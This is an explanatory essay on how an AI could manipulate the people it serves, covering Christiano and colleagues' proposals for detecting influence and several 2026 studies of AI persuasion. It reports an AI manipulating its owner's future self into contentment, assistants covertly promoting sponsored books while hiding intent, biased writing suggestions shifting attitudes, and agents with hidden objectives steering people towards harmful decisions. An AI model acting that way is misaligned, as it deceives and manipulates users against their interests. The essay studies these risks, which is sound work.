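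A single extreme opinion can distort a plain average. If the advertisement made its victim value the outcome at a million, the average would rise to about 990. Limiting how much any single self can add, or using the median, would prevent this. Another problem is that an unusual verdict may be correct, for example if only one self read a sound argument.

The AI also has to predict what would have happened if an attacker had acted differently. Such predictions are relatively easy when the AI is comparing its own possible actions, but harder when another intelligent system chose the advertisement. An AI as capable as the attacker might work through the attacker's options, while a less capable one might know only that someone could be trying to influence people. Christiano and colleagues think general reasoning about such an attacker could be enough, but they are far from certain.

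The altered air makes the method fail even without an attacker. Suppose the AI considers 100 possible atmospheres, and people can think clearly for centuries in only five of them. People in the other 95 slowly lose their reason, and their verdicts dominate the average. By the rule the AI used to detect the advertisement, it should distrust the people who breathed normal air, because they are the exception.

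Christiano and colleagues reply that the average is only a presumption, which other evidence can override. One good reason to override it is that a situation closely resembles the conditions humans are adapted to. The AI would then favour the normal atmosphere without having to understand why the others are harmful. Christiano and colleagues don't favour whatever would have happened by default in the same way, since the default may include an adversary's advertisement.

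This reply works well for air, whose normal composition people can measure. It is less clear whether it works for conditions with no close precedent, such as daily conversation with an AI system, or for helpful novelties, which also take people away from their historical environment. Christiano and colleagues recommend going slowly, isolating people from some changes and perhaps making agreements with other AI systems to limit the pace. They regard this as a general problem of rapid technological change rather than one specific to aligning AI.

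### Judges from another future

An AI may also manipulate the people it is supposed to serve if their future selves rate its plans. For example, an AI that has to gain resources for its owner in a competitive economy might find it easier to manipulate her future self into being content than to gain the resources.

Christiano and colleagues propose separating the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. They describe this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018. The judges ask the AI what it predicts will happen in the other future, much as the vault's owner asks about a plan's results today.

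Suppose the honest plan makes the owner moderately rich, and her future self rates her life 7 out of 10. The manipulative plan leaves her poor but delighted, and her future self rates her life 10. The manipulative plan scores higher if each future self rates her own life. But if the self from the honest future rates both lives, she might give her own a 7 and the manipulated one a 2.

Manipulating the people in a future can no longer raise that future's score, but it could still lower the scores those people give to rival futures, so the choice of judges matters. The judges' preferences may also differ from those of everyone in the future they are judging. Christiano and colleagues mention this as a serious complication but think the basic idea can probably work.

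### How far AI systems can move people

Current AI systems can change people's minds in ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

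| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

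The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it replied with about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

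In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7.

Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies once more. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. The paperclip advertisement has the opposite pattern, with little measurable effect at first and a large effect years later.

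These experiments detect influence much as the comparison among possible selves does. No participant can know what she would have thought after a different conversation. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they talk, so the difference between them afterwards shows the average effect of the conversations.

### Influence that people don't notice

A person who argues with a persuader knows which subject is under discussion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied steering that people had less reason to suspect. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Detection accuracy in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias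 scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI argued for them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Concealment made the AI less persuasive, but its rate was still nearly double the search engine's. In practice, the promotion was hidden from most readers, though the researchers could identify it immediately from their list of sponsored books.

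Participants could also exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose AI had argued for sponsored books. The promoted books may have suited these readers as well as any others would have. Or the AI may have given them a lasting interest that learning about the promotion didn't undo. We can't tell which from the choices they made after the reveal, because the AI had already influenced the people making them.

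An AI can also influence people by suggesting what to write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social questions. These included standardized testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Some participants received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had secretly biased. Their stated attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't realize that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

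*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they saw. The research can't establish cause and effect. If the explanation is right, a person could sincerely approve every step in the chain of trusted selves while someone else chose the options.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. According to Scientific American, telling people before or after the writing task that the AI was biased didn't reduce its influence. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection. Its experiments gave randomly chosen participants a general warning before they talked with a persuasive AI, and one experiment also told a third group about the AI's specific motives. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces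 persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two treatments about a model's political bias rated it about a third of a standard deviation less persuasive. Warnings may help more when people can see that an AI is trying to persuade them than when it influences them by suggesting the next few words of their own sentence.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the system hides from the user. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden objectives led people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the agents which tactics to use.

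The local questions could reveal much of this influence. A truthful AI could report whether a claim was false, or whether an assistant had instructions to promote a book, even if the person had noticed nothing. The experiments are therefore good evidence that sincere judges can miss steering, but they don't show that anyone can produce a change like the one in the paperclip case, which no local question would reveal.

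Researchers find only the changes they think to measure, in the people and over the period they study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly covered public policy and used American and British participants. Most of these experiments also measured the effect of only one session. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or make them accumulate. That question matters more for someone who talks to the same AI system every day for years.
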